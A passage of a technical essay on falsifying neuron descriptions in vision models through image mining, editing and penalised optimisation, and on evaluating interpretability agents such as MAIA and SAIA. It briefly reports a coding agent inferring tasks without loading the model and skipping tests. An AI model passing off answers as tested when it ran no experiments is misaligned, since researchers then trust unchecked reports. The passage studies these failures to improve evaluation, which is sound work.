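4. Mix the first hundred or so with images that fit the description, and ask people who haven't seen the scores which ones fit.

For silent images the tester reverses the order, keeping the photographs that match the description well and sorting them by activation, lowest first.

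Mining finds rare exceptions that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a unit fires on 500 photographs, of which 495 show stripes and five show bicycle wheels. A random sample of 50 has a 59% chance of including no wheels. Sorting all 500 from worst to best match for "stripes" should put the wheels near the top of the list. But mined images can't be used to estimate how common the exceptions are, because the tester picked them for being exceptions.

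People need to check the images at the top of the list because the matching model's mistakes also end up there. If the description is right, every image there is one of those mistakes, such as a zebra half hidden by a tree.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, mine silent images in a slightly different way. For each of a unit's top images, they look for the most similar image with a weak activation:

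x⁻ = the image x most similar to x⁺, among those with a(x) < μ

Here x⁺ is the top image, a(x) is the activation and μ is the unit's mean activation over the collection. The paper's example is a unit that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a language model given only the top images may label it a "cat" unit. The weakly activating images closest to the top image should show cats without cartons, which are counterexamples to "cat".

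The researchers use such pairs to write descriptions by asking a vision-language model what the top images contain that the others lack. They report that this makes the descriptions more specific and more faithful. Only one of their three measures can penalise a description for being too specific, because it compares activations with a model's ratings of real photographs. The other two use images generated from the description.

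Among images that don't activate the stripe unit, the closest to a zebra on savanna would probably show brown horses on savanna. These images rule out the description "savanna animals" but not "zebras", because brown horses aren't zebras. This kind of mining can therefore correct a description that names something in the background, but not one that is too narrow.

### Editing out the described feature

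Researchers can also make an image that doesn't fit the description by removing the described feature from one that does. If the unit still fires, the edited image is a counterexample. In a test like this, *LINE* uses an image-to-image model to remove the labelled concept and measures how far the activation drops.

The result depends on what else the edit removes. For the unit that fires on dry grass, painting out the zebra leaves the grass, so the unit still fires, which refutes the description "zebras". For the stripe unit, painting out the zebra also removes the stripes, so the activation drops and "zebras" passes the test even though it is wrong. To refute it, the editor would have to remove the animal but keep its pattern, for example by turning the zebra into a sofa with the same stripes. A large drop therefore shows only that the cause was somewhere in the changed part of the image,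 which may contain much more than the description names.

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) studies the human brain using three groups of images for each concept: images that show it, edited copies without it, and images of things that often accompany it. A model trained on brain scans predicts the response to each image, and the researchers search for brain areas that respond to the concept but not to the things that usually accompany it. A tester could use the same three groups of images for a vision unit, but someone has to think of the accompanying things first. For "zebras", they might list grass and horses but not stripes.

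A tester can also produce silent images by keeping the described feature in an image and editing its surroundings. For example, moving the zebra off the dry grass stops the dry-grass unit from responding.

### Optimising with a penalty

Mining can find only existing photographs, and edits stay close to an existing picture. An optimiser can go further by changing an image step by step to raise the unit's activation. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the standard version, activation maximisation, which adds a regularisation term to penalise images that don't look like photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply.

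Left to itself, activation maximisation on the stripe unit may well produce more zebras. To look for counterexamples, the tester can add a penalty for matching the description and search for the image x with the highest value of

J(x) = a(x)/T − λ × m(x) − ρ × R(x)

T is the threshold for firing, so a(x)/T is above 1 when the unit fires. m(x) is a matching model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the image fits the description. R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ and ρ set the size of the two penalties. For silent images, the tester would instead reward the match and penalise the activation:

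K(x) = m(x) − λ × a(x)/T − ρ × R(x)

The table shows how J changes with λ for three ordinary photographs, for which R is zero:

| Image | a(x)/T | m(x) | J with λ = 0 | J with λ = 1 | J with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.55 | −93.5 |
| Striped deckchair | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.35 | −3.6 |
| Grey wall | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −1.9 |

The search selects the zebra with no penalty, the deckchair with a moderate one, and the grey wall with a very large one, because the activation then hardly affects the result. A tester who doesn't want to choose λ can set a limit on m(x) and look for the image with the highest activation among those within the limit.

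Some circularity comes back through m(x), because the matching model works from the description. If it scores anything striped as zebra-like and gives the deckchair 0.9, the deckchair's J falls to 0.5 at λ = 1, below the zebra's. The penalty then keeps the search from finding the images the tester needs. Repeating the search with a different matching model gives some protection.

The tester also has to choose whether the optimiser adjusts the pixels directly or adjusts the prompt given to a text-to-image model. Adjusting the prompt, as LINE does, keeps the images closer to photographs. In each round, LINE gives a language model the concepts tried so far with their scores, and the language model proposes a new one. The text-to-image model generates images of that concept, and the unit's mean activation becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept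 to cover the best three. In one case, the search began with "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated the neuron more strongly, and the language model suggested "physical exercise" as the broader concept.

LINE has no penalty for staying close to the current description, so for the stripe unit it could spend ten rounds on zebra foals and zebra herds. It does start from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes as well as the five that score highest, which gives it some chance of beginning elsewhere. An evolutionary version with the penalty would work like this:

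1. Write several dozen prompts on unrelated subjects, without looking at the description.
2. Generate a few images from each prompt and calculate their average J.
3. Keep the best prompts, and have a language model vary and combine them.
4. Repeat for a number of rounds fixed in advance.
5. Generate new images from the best prompts, and check whether the unit fires on those too.

A prompt about beach furniture might score slightly better than the rest because some of the chairs had stripes, and later rounds could build on that.

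### When almost any image will do

Optimising pixels has a serious flaw, because the optimiser can change a unit's response without visibly changing the image. The same problem affects a network's output. An adversarial example is an image with a small, carefully calculated change that makes a network give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes how a classifier can recognise a panda in one picture but not in another that a person can't tell apart from it. Units inside a network can be targeted in the same way because they also depend on the pixels.

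Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a unit because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 0.02, always in the direction that raises the total, adds about 30 to the activation. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by less than 0.1, because they mostly cancel out. Real units aren't this simple, but they also add up many small contributions.

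*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined 10,000 successful attacks on the image encoder of a CLIP model, none of which changed any value in an image by more than 0.02. When the researchers passed the encoder's activity through a sparse autoencoder, the model still misclassified most of the altered images. The autoencoder's learned features must therefore carry much of the adversarial change.

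With such a change, a picture of a brick wall could make the stripe unit fire. The picture would be a counterexample to "stripes" by the definition used so far, even though "stripes" is the correct description. The same trick would work against almost any description of almost any unit, so it gives no reason to prefer one description to another. The penalty for matching the description doesn't help, because a brick wall doesn't match "stripes" and so isn't penalised. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) discusses regularisation as a way to reduce these artefacts, but also uses activation maximisation to make adversarial examples.

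Someone worried about deliberate attacks on a model would care about the brick wall. A description, though, is meant to say which recognisable things make a unit fire, so a counterexample should meet three conditions:

- It is natural. It looks like something a camera could have taken, and the unit's response survives slight blurring, cropping or resaving.
- It is repeatable. The unit responds in the same way to new images of the same thing, preferably from another source.
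- It is describable. Someone can say what the images show well enough for another person to find or make more of them.

To check that a result repeats, the tester might require the unit to fire on at least eight of ten new images of the same subject. The stripe unit fires on 93% of striped images, so striped deckchairs would pass about 97% of the time. If a photograph of a fence had made the unit fire by a fluke, new images of fences would almost never pass.

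| Candidate against "zebras" | Natural? | Repeatable? | Describable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped deckchair | yes | yes | yes |
| Brick wall with invisible changes | no | no, for new photographs of walls | no |
| One fence photograph, when other fences leave the unit silent | yes | no | yes |
| Coloured swirls that always make the unit fire | no | yes | hardly |

A tester must be able to describe the images used as a counterexample, but doesn't need to know what the unit detects. If photographs of corn reliably fail to activate a unit, the description "corn" is wrong, even if the tester has no better one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows a neuron whose weakly activating images make it easy to see that it isn't a corn detector, although it is hard to say what it does detect.

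### Who decides what counts

These conditions leave room for judgement, which someone can use to keep a description they favour. A defender of "zebras" who is shown the striped deckchair might say that the fabric has a zebra pattern, that the picture looks artificial, that the activation is only just above the threshold, or that the unit has a second function which "zebras" was never meant to cover. Each reply might be fair in some case, but a defender who can choose among them after seeing the result will never have to give up the description.

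Vague wording makes this easier. In the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that many of the best-performing descriptions of language-model neurons are extremely vague. They quote a suggestion by Huang and colleagues to write descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language. That would settle many borderline cases in text, but it would be harder to do for images, because someone would still have to define visual categories such as "zebra".

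A critic can also accept counterexamples too readily. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to respond to reasoning because they were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. They first inserted a few words typical of each feature's reasoning examples into ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

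They tested 248 of the remaining features, using the language model Gemini 3 Pro to run both searches. It wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and it reworded reasoning so that the feature would stop activating. The researchers decided in advance that the text without reasoning had to exceed half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and that the reworded reasoning had to stay below a twentieth of it. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three valid examples of each kind. None of the 248 features counted as a genuine reasoning feature, and the model rejected 236 of them with high confidence.

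Fixed thresholds prevent arguments about whether a feature was active enough. But Gemini proposed what each feature detected, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. One example of text without reasoning is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, though one could object that explaining what is wrong with a machine involves some reasoning. The procedure, as Ma and colleagues describe it, has no independent judge to settle this.

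Three counterexamples of each kind also don't show how often a description fails. They refute the claim that a feature always tracks reasoning, but a feature that tracks it 95% of the time could fail the same test. Similarly, the stripe unit could fire on at least 90% of zebra images and still fail to fire on a few, so a tester who finds a counterexample should estimate how common such images are.

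The test is fairer if the defender and the critic agree on the rules before the search. They write down what fits the description, how many new images must show the same effect before a counterexample counts, and which kinds of image are excluded. People who haven't seen the activations then apply those rules. If the rules exclude blurred pictures of deckchairs, they must also exclude the blurred zebras that counted in the description's favour. The defender can still reword the description, but the new wording is a new claim and needs its own test.

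### When the search finds nothing

How much an unsuccessful search is worth depends on how the tester chose the images. If they were n independent random draws from a stated population, and none was a counterexample, there is a simple upper bound on the failure rate p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

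With 50 draws the bound is about 6%, with 300 it is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The bound holds only for the population the images came from. If the unit fires on all 300 generated zebras, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of the zebras that this generator produces from these prompts. Three hundred near-copies of ten pictures give much weaker evidence than 300 independent samples.

Even a bound of 1% may be too loose to be useful. In the collection of 50,000 photographs, the stripe unit fires on 500, including all 100 that show zebras. The other 400 are counterexamples to "zebras", but they make up only 0.8% of the photographs without zebras. A random sample of 300 photographs without zebras has a 9% chance of containing no counterexamples. If it contains none, the 1% bound still allows for 499 counterexamples, nearly five times the number of zebra photographs. A random sample of ten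 from the 500 photographs the unit fires on would almost certainly include a counterexample.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to mining or optimisation, because neither draws images at random. How much a failed search supports a description depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. A tester can measure this by running the search on descriptions known to be wrong, such as deliberately narrowed class names for output units. If the search breaks 90 of 100 wrong descriptions and no correct ones, then finding nothing favours the description by 10 to 1, and someone who was 50% sure of it would become about 91% sure. If the search breaks only 20 of the 100, finding nothing favours the description by 1.25 to 1, and 50% becomes about 56%. The wrong descriptions should resemble the mistakes the tester is worried about, because a search that easily breaks broad descriptions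 may be poor at breaking narrow ones.

### Revising the description

When the search finds a counterexample, the natural next step is to improve the description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, with the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 neurons that Huang and colleagues later tested. They asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had the description revised based on the results. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that this raised the scores, but not by how much.

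GPT-4 had to generate the counterexamples itself, so the step could correct only mistakes for which it could produce one. A later method, from Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, relies less on the model for counterexamples. It uses similarity to find close negative sentences to expose descriptions that are too broad, much as Bouanani and colleagues do with images.

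Revising a description may only patch it. If a picture of a deckchair breaks the description "zebras", it becomes "zebras and deckchairs", and after a picture of a striped shirt it becomes "zebras, deckchairs and striped shirts". Each version accounts for every image seen so far. The latest would still miss tigers, awnings and road markings, and we can't discover this by testing it on the images that prompted the revisions.

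Repeated testing also gives a poor description more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a tester checks each version on 50 random images and stops at the first version with no failures. A version that fails on 5% of images has about an 8% chance of passing. If the tester tries up to ten such versions, the chance that one passes is about 55%. The tester would then report a failure rate below 6%, based on 50 images without a failure, and not mention the earlier versions that failed.

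The remedy is a final test on images that played no part in the search. Before the first revision, the tester sets aside a random sample from the population the description is supposed to cover, and measures the unit on those images only when the wording is final. The 3/n bound then applies again, however many revisions came before. If the description fails and the tester revises it, those images have become part of the search, and the next version needs a new set.

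## Letting an agent design the experiments

In all the procedures so far, a person has to think of rival descriptions, plan the edits, choose where to search and read the results. An interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools, can do these jobs instead. It proposes descriptions of a unit, runs experiments and revises the descriptions in light of the results. It can test any image that it can put into words, so after a few zebras it can try a striped deckchair. Whether it does so depends on how it picks its experiments and when it stops.

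### MAIA's tools and loop

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* introduced the agent MAIA in April 2024. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Several generations of newer models have since surpassed GPT-4V, so MAIA's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later agents kept much of its design.

MAIA investigates a unit by writing short Python programs. The researchers' software runs each program and returns the results. The programs can call on these tools:

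- a function that measures the unit's activation on any image and highlights the regions where it is strongest
- a search for the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix
- a describer, which puts images into words or summarises what several have in common
- a log, which keeps results for later experiments

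The researchers' instructions set out a loop:

1. Run an experiment. MAIA often starts with the top photographs.
2. Summarise what the activating images have in common, ignoring earlier hypotheses.
3. List several hypotheses, both general and specific. Some can name two or more unrelated things.
4. Write a program that tests all of them.
5. Update the list, and repeat until each hypothesis is proved or disproved.
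6. Write a final description and a short label.

One of MAIA's instructions conflicts with the rest by telling it to update its hypotheses only if the new images activate the unit more than earlier ones did. In Section 6, a striped deckchair activated the stripe unit slightly less than a zebra did, so an agent that followed this rule literally would ignore the deckchair and keep the description "zebras". The rule makes some sense because MAIA's task was to find what activates a neuron most, but an agent trying to find everything that makes a unit fire has to take account of every counterexample.

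The describer is a fresh instance of GPT-4V without access to the experiment's history. The researchers added it to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has just proposed "neckties" may find neckties in an ambiguous picture. MAIA tended to use it when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. A fresh instance can correct a misreading, but it has no influence on which images MAIA generates. Because MAIA also runs on GPT-4V, the two probably share blind spots. Anyone who builds a similar tool should check that the describing model can't see the prompts, because MAIA's example programs pass them along as image titles.

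### The bow-tie neuron

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, which developed MAIA, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The photographs that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes and designed experiments to test each one. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response increased.

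This is an edited pair like those in Section 5. If the editor left the face alone, the chin and the expression were the same in both pictures, so neither can explain the increase. Nearly all pictures generated from "neckties" would also have included a chin, so we could not have used them to tell whether the unit was responding to the necktie or the chin.

The experiment does not rule out other descriptions, such as "formal clothes" and "things worn around the neck", which both predict that a bow tie will raise the response. MAIA also tried bow ties on a pet and on a child, which helps separate the effect of the tie from that of the rest of a formal outfit. A scarf or a dog collar would test "things worn around the neck", but MAIA would first have to generate that description.

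### Scoring MAIA's descriptions

The researchers ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, DINO and the image encoder of CLIP. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, which labels a unit from its top images without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the units, taking a median of seven interactions per unit and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

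To score the descriptions of a unit, the researchers used this procedure:

1. GPT-4 takes each of the three descriptions and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. This makes 42 prompts.
2. Another instance of GPT-4 picks, for each description, the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. The generator draws the images, and the researchers measure the unit's activation on them.

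A good description should have a high average activation on its best-fitting images and a low one on its worst-fitting images. Pooling the prompts allows images made from one description to provide evidence against another. For example, if MILAN describes the stripe unit as "zebras" and MAIA describes it as "stripes", the pool will probably include a striped shirt. If GPT-4 counts the shirt among the worst fits for "zebras", its high activation lowers that description's score. But GPT-4 could instead pick seven neutral images, such as one of a red bus, and leave the shirt out. And if MILAN, MAIA and the human expert all say "zebras", the pool is unlikely to contain a striped shirt, and all three descriptions will score well.

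The researchers acknowledge that the method "primarily discriminates between labeling procedures" and is informative only if the procedures lead to relevant prompts. Its results rank the three sources of descriptions but don't show that the best source's descriptions are correct.

On ResNet-152, the best-fitting images produced an average activation of 3.50 for MAIA, 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the experts. On CLIP, the averages were 3.41, 2.79 and 3.29. Average activations for the worst-fitting images differed little between the three. The gap between best-fitting and worst-fitting images varied greatly by layer. In the last stage of ResNet-152, MAIA's best-fitting images averaged 7.10 and its worst-fitting ones 1.74. In the first stage after the initial layer, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69, and the experts' best-fitting images activated the units less than their worst-fitting ones did.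 Units in early layers often respond to edges and simple textures, which are hard to put into words or draw on request.

Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons. Each uses a detector for whatever a short text names, and the neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the thing is present. About half respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

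Online workers saw the correct answer and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%. The experts described only about 21 of the neurons, and ten workers judged each comparison. With about 210 judgements, the margin of error is roughly 7 points, so 53% is effectively a tie. The paper gives a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small for that many judgements.

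Workers had to choose one description even if both were wrong. In the paper's example, the correct answer is "tail" and the options are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly closer but too narrow. Similarly, workers would probably choose "zebras" over "circular objects" for the stripes neuron. Synthetic neurons allow a stricter test, because the tester can run the detector on a large photograph collection and measure the precision and recall of each description.

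### Poor edits and early conclusions

The researchers tested MAIA with some of its tools removed or replaced to see which mattered. With only the top photographs, its best-fitting images on CLIP had an average activation of 2.34, compared with 3.62 with Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with DALL-E 3, a better generator. In the same order, the averages were 3.53, 3.56 and 4.64 on ResNet-152, and 1.48, 1.98 and 1.88 on DINO. The researchers conclude that MAIA works best when it starts with real photographs and then tests generated images, and that its tools may limit it more than its skill in using them. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which also uses generated images and so favours descriptions already refined on them.

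The image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions. Stable Diffusion had trouble attaching properties to the right parts of a picture. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with edits that depended on the position of other objects, and with unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase. Instructions to remove something worked badly, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements instead, such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. They are a particular problem for finding counterexamples, because the most useful edits are often strange ones that InstructPix2Pix was likely to get wrong, such as turning a zebra into a sofa with the same stripes.

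MAIA also stopped testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the top photographs had. It then gave a final description specific to that picture, without testing whether a more general one would fit. The researchers say that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on small samples. MIT CSAIL also reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its initial hypothesis.

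MAIA did better on a task where the researchers listed the alternatives in advance. They trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each linked to a particular background, so that some units came to depend on the background. MAIA had to decide whether each of 50 units responded to a single breed regardless of background. The researchers gave it the names of the four breeds and five backgrounds, and told it to reject a unit if anything else activated it. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different surroundings, much like the crossed design in Section 5.

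MAIA kept 22 units. When the researchers retrained the classifier's final step on these units alone, it correctly identified 83.7% of dogs in test images that paired the breeds with different backgrounds. Accuracy was 73.1% for the original classifier and 75.7% with 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. This is stronger evidence than the activation scores because nobody made the test images from MAIA's descriptions. But a tester studying the stripe unit has no such list of alternatives to give the agent.

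### SAIA's self-check

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, October 2025) presented SAIA, an agent that checks its own conclusions. SAIA studies a model's class scores instead of its hidden units. For example, it looks for things other than a vase, such as flowers, that raise a classifier's "vase" score.

SAIA begins like MAIA, with similar tools but a newer language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it reaches a conclusion, a check begins:

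1. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that show the object with the named attribute, and ten for images that show the object without it.
2. A generator draws the images, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA accepts the conclusion and stops.
4. Otherwise it receives all twenty images with their scores, along with the ten highest-scoring real photographs, and starts a new round of experiments.

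In one case SAIA concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the check, pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. If no conclusion has passed after ten rounds, SAIA stops and returns the best one. Most runs took two to four rounds.

The instructions for a new round also correct some of MAIA's weaknesses. They present the failed conclusion as the work of "a fellow scientist", which may make the model less likely to defend it. They also require SAIA to group all the high-scoring images together, whichever set they came from, and to explain the unexpected high scores as well as the expected ones. SAIA would therefore have to explain why a striped deckchair scored highly in the set without zebras.

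Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers that they built to rely on particular attributes, with 18 types of reliance in all. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, a bird classifier that relies on beaches gives a bird its full score on a beach and a reduced score elsewhere. They tested both a large reduction and a milder one.

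The researchers measured how well each conclusion predicted the classifier's scores on ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. SAIA's conclusions became more predictive over successive rounds. They did better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and better than the most predictive conclusion from ten independent MAIA-style agents. Using ten agents makes the comparison fairer, because SAIA's ten rounds also give it extra chances to succeed by luck. However, SAIA still has an advantage because this measure closely resembles the check it had to pass.

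The comparison with the known answers avoids this problem. GPT-4 received the correct description and two conclusions, and chose the conclusion closer to the description. With the large reduction, it chose SAIA's in 59 to 62% of comparisons with each of the three alternatives: the MAIA-style agent, the group of ten and a method that used only top images. No preference would give 50%, so SAIA had a modest advantage.

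### What a failed prediction adds

When its predictions fail the self-check, the agent must revise its conclusion, whereas in a one-off test the failure would only lower the reported score. The self-check is also stronger than a test on positive images alone because it includes images of the same object without the attribute.

Evidence from language models suggests that such checks help. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explain circuits, groups of components that perform a task together. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by interfering with the component. When the researchers removed the testing step, the share of tasks that the agent described correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. They also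 tried Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing any steps. It interfered with a component to test its explanation in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four cases it inferred the task from examples without loading the model.

However, both groups of images in SAIA's check come from the description. If the same check were run on the stripe unit with the description "zebras", one group would show zebras and the other would show, for example, horses, elephants and cows. The unit would fire on the zebras and on few of the others, so the wrong description would pass the check and the agent would stop after one round without revising it. Even if one of the ten other animals were a tiger, the two groups' averages would remain far apart.

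One remedy is to also test a description against competing ones. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent for language-model features that keeps several hypotheses at once and designs tests to distinguish between them. For each hypothesis, it writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched texts that should not. It can stop early when the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear. Meeting these conditions is weak evidence for the hypothesis if the agent looked only at cases that fit it, as the language models tested by Jhaveri and colleagues tended to do.

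### Two causes at once

Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that each rely on two attributes. Five give a full score only if both attributes are present (AND), and the other five give one if either is present (OR). For example, an AND classifier for buses gives a full score only to a red bus in a city, while the OR version gives one to any red bus and to any bus in a city.

| Agent | Type | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
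|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA | AND | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| MAIA-style | AND | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| SAIA | OR | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| MAIA-style | OR | 60% | 40% | 0% |

There were five classifiers of each type, so each 20% represents one classifier. SAIA found both attributes in four AND classifiers and one OR classifier. If the two types were equally difficult and SAIA solved five of the ten, a split at least this favourable to AND would happen by chance about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the reasoning about positive tests.

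Suppose an agent has found one attribute and concludes that the classifier responds to "buses in a city". This description is too broad for the AND classifier, and an image of a blue bus in a city will refute it. The description is too narrow for the OR classifier, just as "zebras" is for the stripe unit, so an agent that relies on images of buses in cities has no reason to keep looking.

SAIA also tests buses outside cities, and a red one would show that the description is incomplete. But the check compares averages, and a few red buses may not change them enough. Suppose a full score is 1, a reduced score is 0.1, and one generated bus in ten is red:

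| Classifier | Average for buses in a city | Average for buses elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| OR | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The largest possible difference is 0.9. The AND classifier falls far short of it, so the agent has to revise its conclusion, but the OR classifier comes close, so the agent will probably stop. If nine generated buses in ten were red, the incomplete description would pass the check for the AND classifier instead of the OR classifier. The check is therefore most likely to miss an alternative cause that the generator rarely draws. Looking at individual images would help, since a single red bus with a score of 1 is a counterexample regardless of the average.

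In three of its four failures on OR classifiers, SAIA found neither attribute. Only the other failure fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that SAIA did badly on these classifiers because it stopped once it had found one attribute. They also observe that SAIA sometimes named something that accompanies the real cause. For a classifier that responds to wooden benches or benches on a beach, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, presumably because such benches are often wooden.

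Edits can also hide both causes. If an agent takes a red bus in a city and paints it blue, the OR classifier's score stays high because of the city. If it moves the red bus to the countryside, the score stays high because of the colour, so each attribute seems irrelevant. Adding each attribute separately to a blue bus in the countryside would reveal both causes. With an AND classifier, removing either attribute lowers the score, but adding only one has no effect. An agent that doesn't know which kind of classifier it has should try both removing and adding attributes, or test all four combinations.

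After finding one cause, the agent can also exclude every image that shows that cause and search the rest for images with high scores. Li and colleagues propose a tree-structured series of experiments that would make the agent look for more than one attribute.

### Reliances that nobody expects

Some of the 130 classifiers rely on a person's age or gender in ways that match common stereotypes. For example, one apron classifier gives higher scores when a woman wears the apron. Others reverse the stereotype, such as one that gives higher scores when a man wears the apron. SAIA's conclusions were less predictive for the reversed classifiers but still improved over the rounds.

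The researchers think the language model's existing associations limit the hypotheses it generates and may introduce confirmation bias. This also suggests that some of SAIA's success on the other classifiers came from guesses based on those associations. A model that associates aprons with women can name the right attribute with little evidence, and the reversed classifiers remove that advantage.

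The image generator adds its own associations, and when asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters with a tie classifier that relies on the wearer being a man. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of men from none to all. SAIA found the right attribute every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, because if every tie is on a man, the scores are all high and don't reveal that the wearer's gender matters.

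SAIA handled cruder failures fairly well. When the researchers replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80% of affected trials and either ignored the images or changed its approach. A picture of a man in a tie is harder to spot than an irrelevant image because it looks like a correct response to the prompt.

The researchers also checked five of SAIA's conclusions about existing models on real photographs. They chose photographs with and without the named attribute and compared the average scores:

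| Model and object | Difference on generated images | Difference on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, so the generator had not invented them. But their sizes changed a lot, and the effect for wine glasses nearly disappeared on real photographs. The conclusions still determined which photographs to compare, so the check doesn't show what else raises the scores.

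### What a known answer can validate

A tester can measure how often a method is right by using units with known answers, which most real units don't have. The tester can also build in a particular difficulty, such as a second cause or a reversed stereotype, and see whether the method still gives the right answer. The OR classifiers exposed a weakness that would have been hard to notice in a real model, because nobody would have known that a second attribute was missing.

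But synthetic units are easier to describe than many real ones. Each is built from a phrase, so it has a correct description in words. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have a single correct description, because some respond to several unrelated things and others to graphical patterns that have no name. MAIA's developers checked that their detector could reliably find every concept they used. This excluded edges and patterns such as the spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels, although real units respond to both. The detector can also make mistakes, so a synthetic "stripes" neuron responds to whatever the detector labels as stripes.

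*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent against a seemingly more realistic standard, six published expert analyses of language-model circuits. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14 tool calls per component. It matched the experts about as often as the same model did when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. Designing experiments may have added little, but the comparison had serious flaws. Claude could recite one of the published circuits from memory and guess much of another without running any experiments.

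The experts' answers weren't always reliable either. They had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but it attended most strongly to that position in only 42% of 150 new examples.

The circuits that Khan and colleagues used avoid most of these problems. They come from small programs that researchers turned into language-model components and then retrained to look more natural, so the correct answers are known and an agent is unlikely to have memorised them. On 84 such circuits, Gemini 3.1 Pro described 83% of the tasks correctly, more than any other model tested. Khan and colleagues then gave three of the models a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of ten component descriptions correct for Claude Sonnet 4.6, six for GPT-5.4 and one for Gemini. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the right answer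 for causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but someone who chose an agent by its benchmark score would have picked Gemini. A tester should therefore also try an agent on a few real units that people have already studied by hand, preferably ones whose descriptions nobody has published.

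## Checking the agent for confirmation bias

An agent can describe a unit correctly by guessing well or remembering a published answer, without running any test that could have proved it wrong. The description doesn't reveal this, so a tester also needs to check how the agent chose its tests and whether it used the results. The most direct evidence comes from three 2026 studies, which use number puzzles, components of language models, and records of other agents' work rather than vision units.

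### Number puzzles

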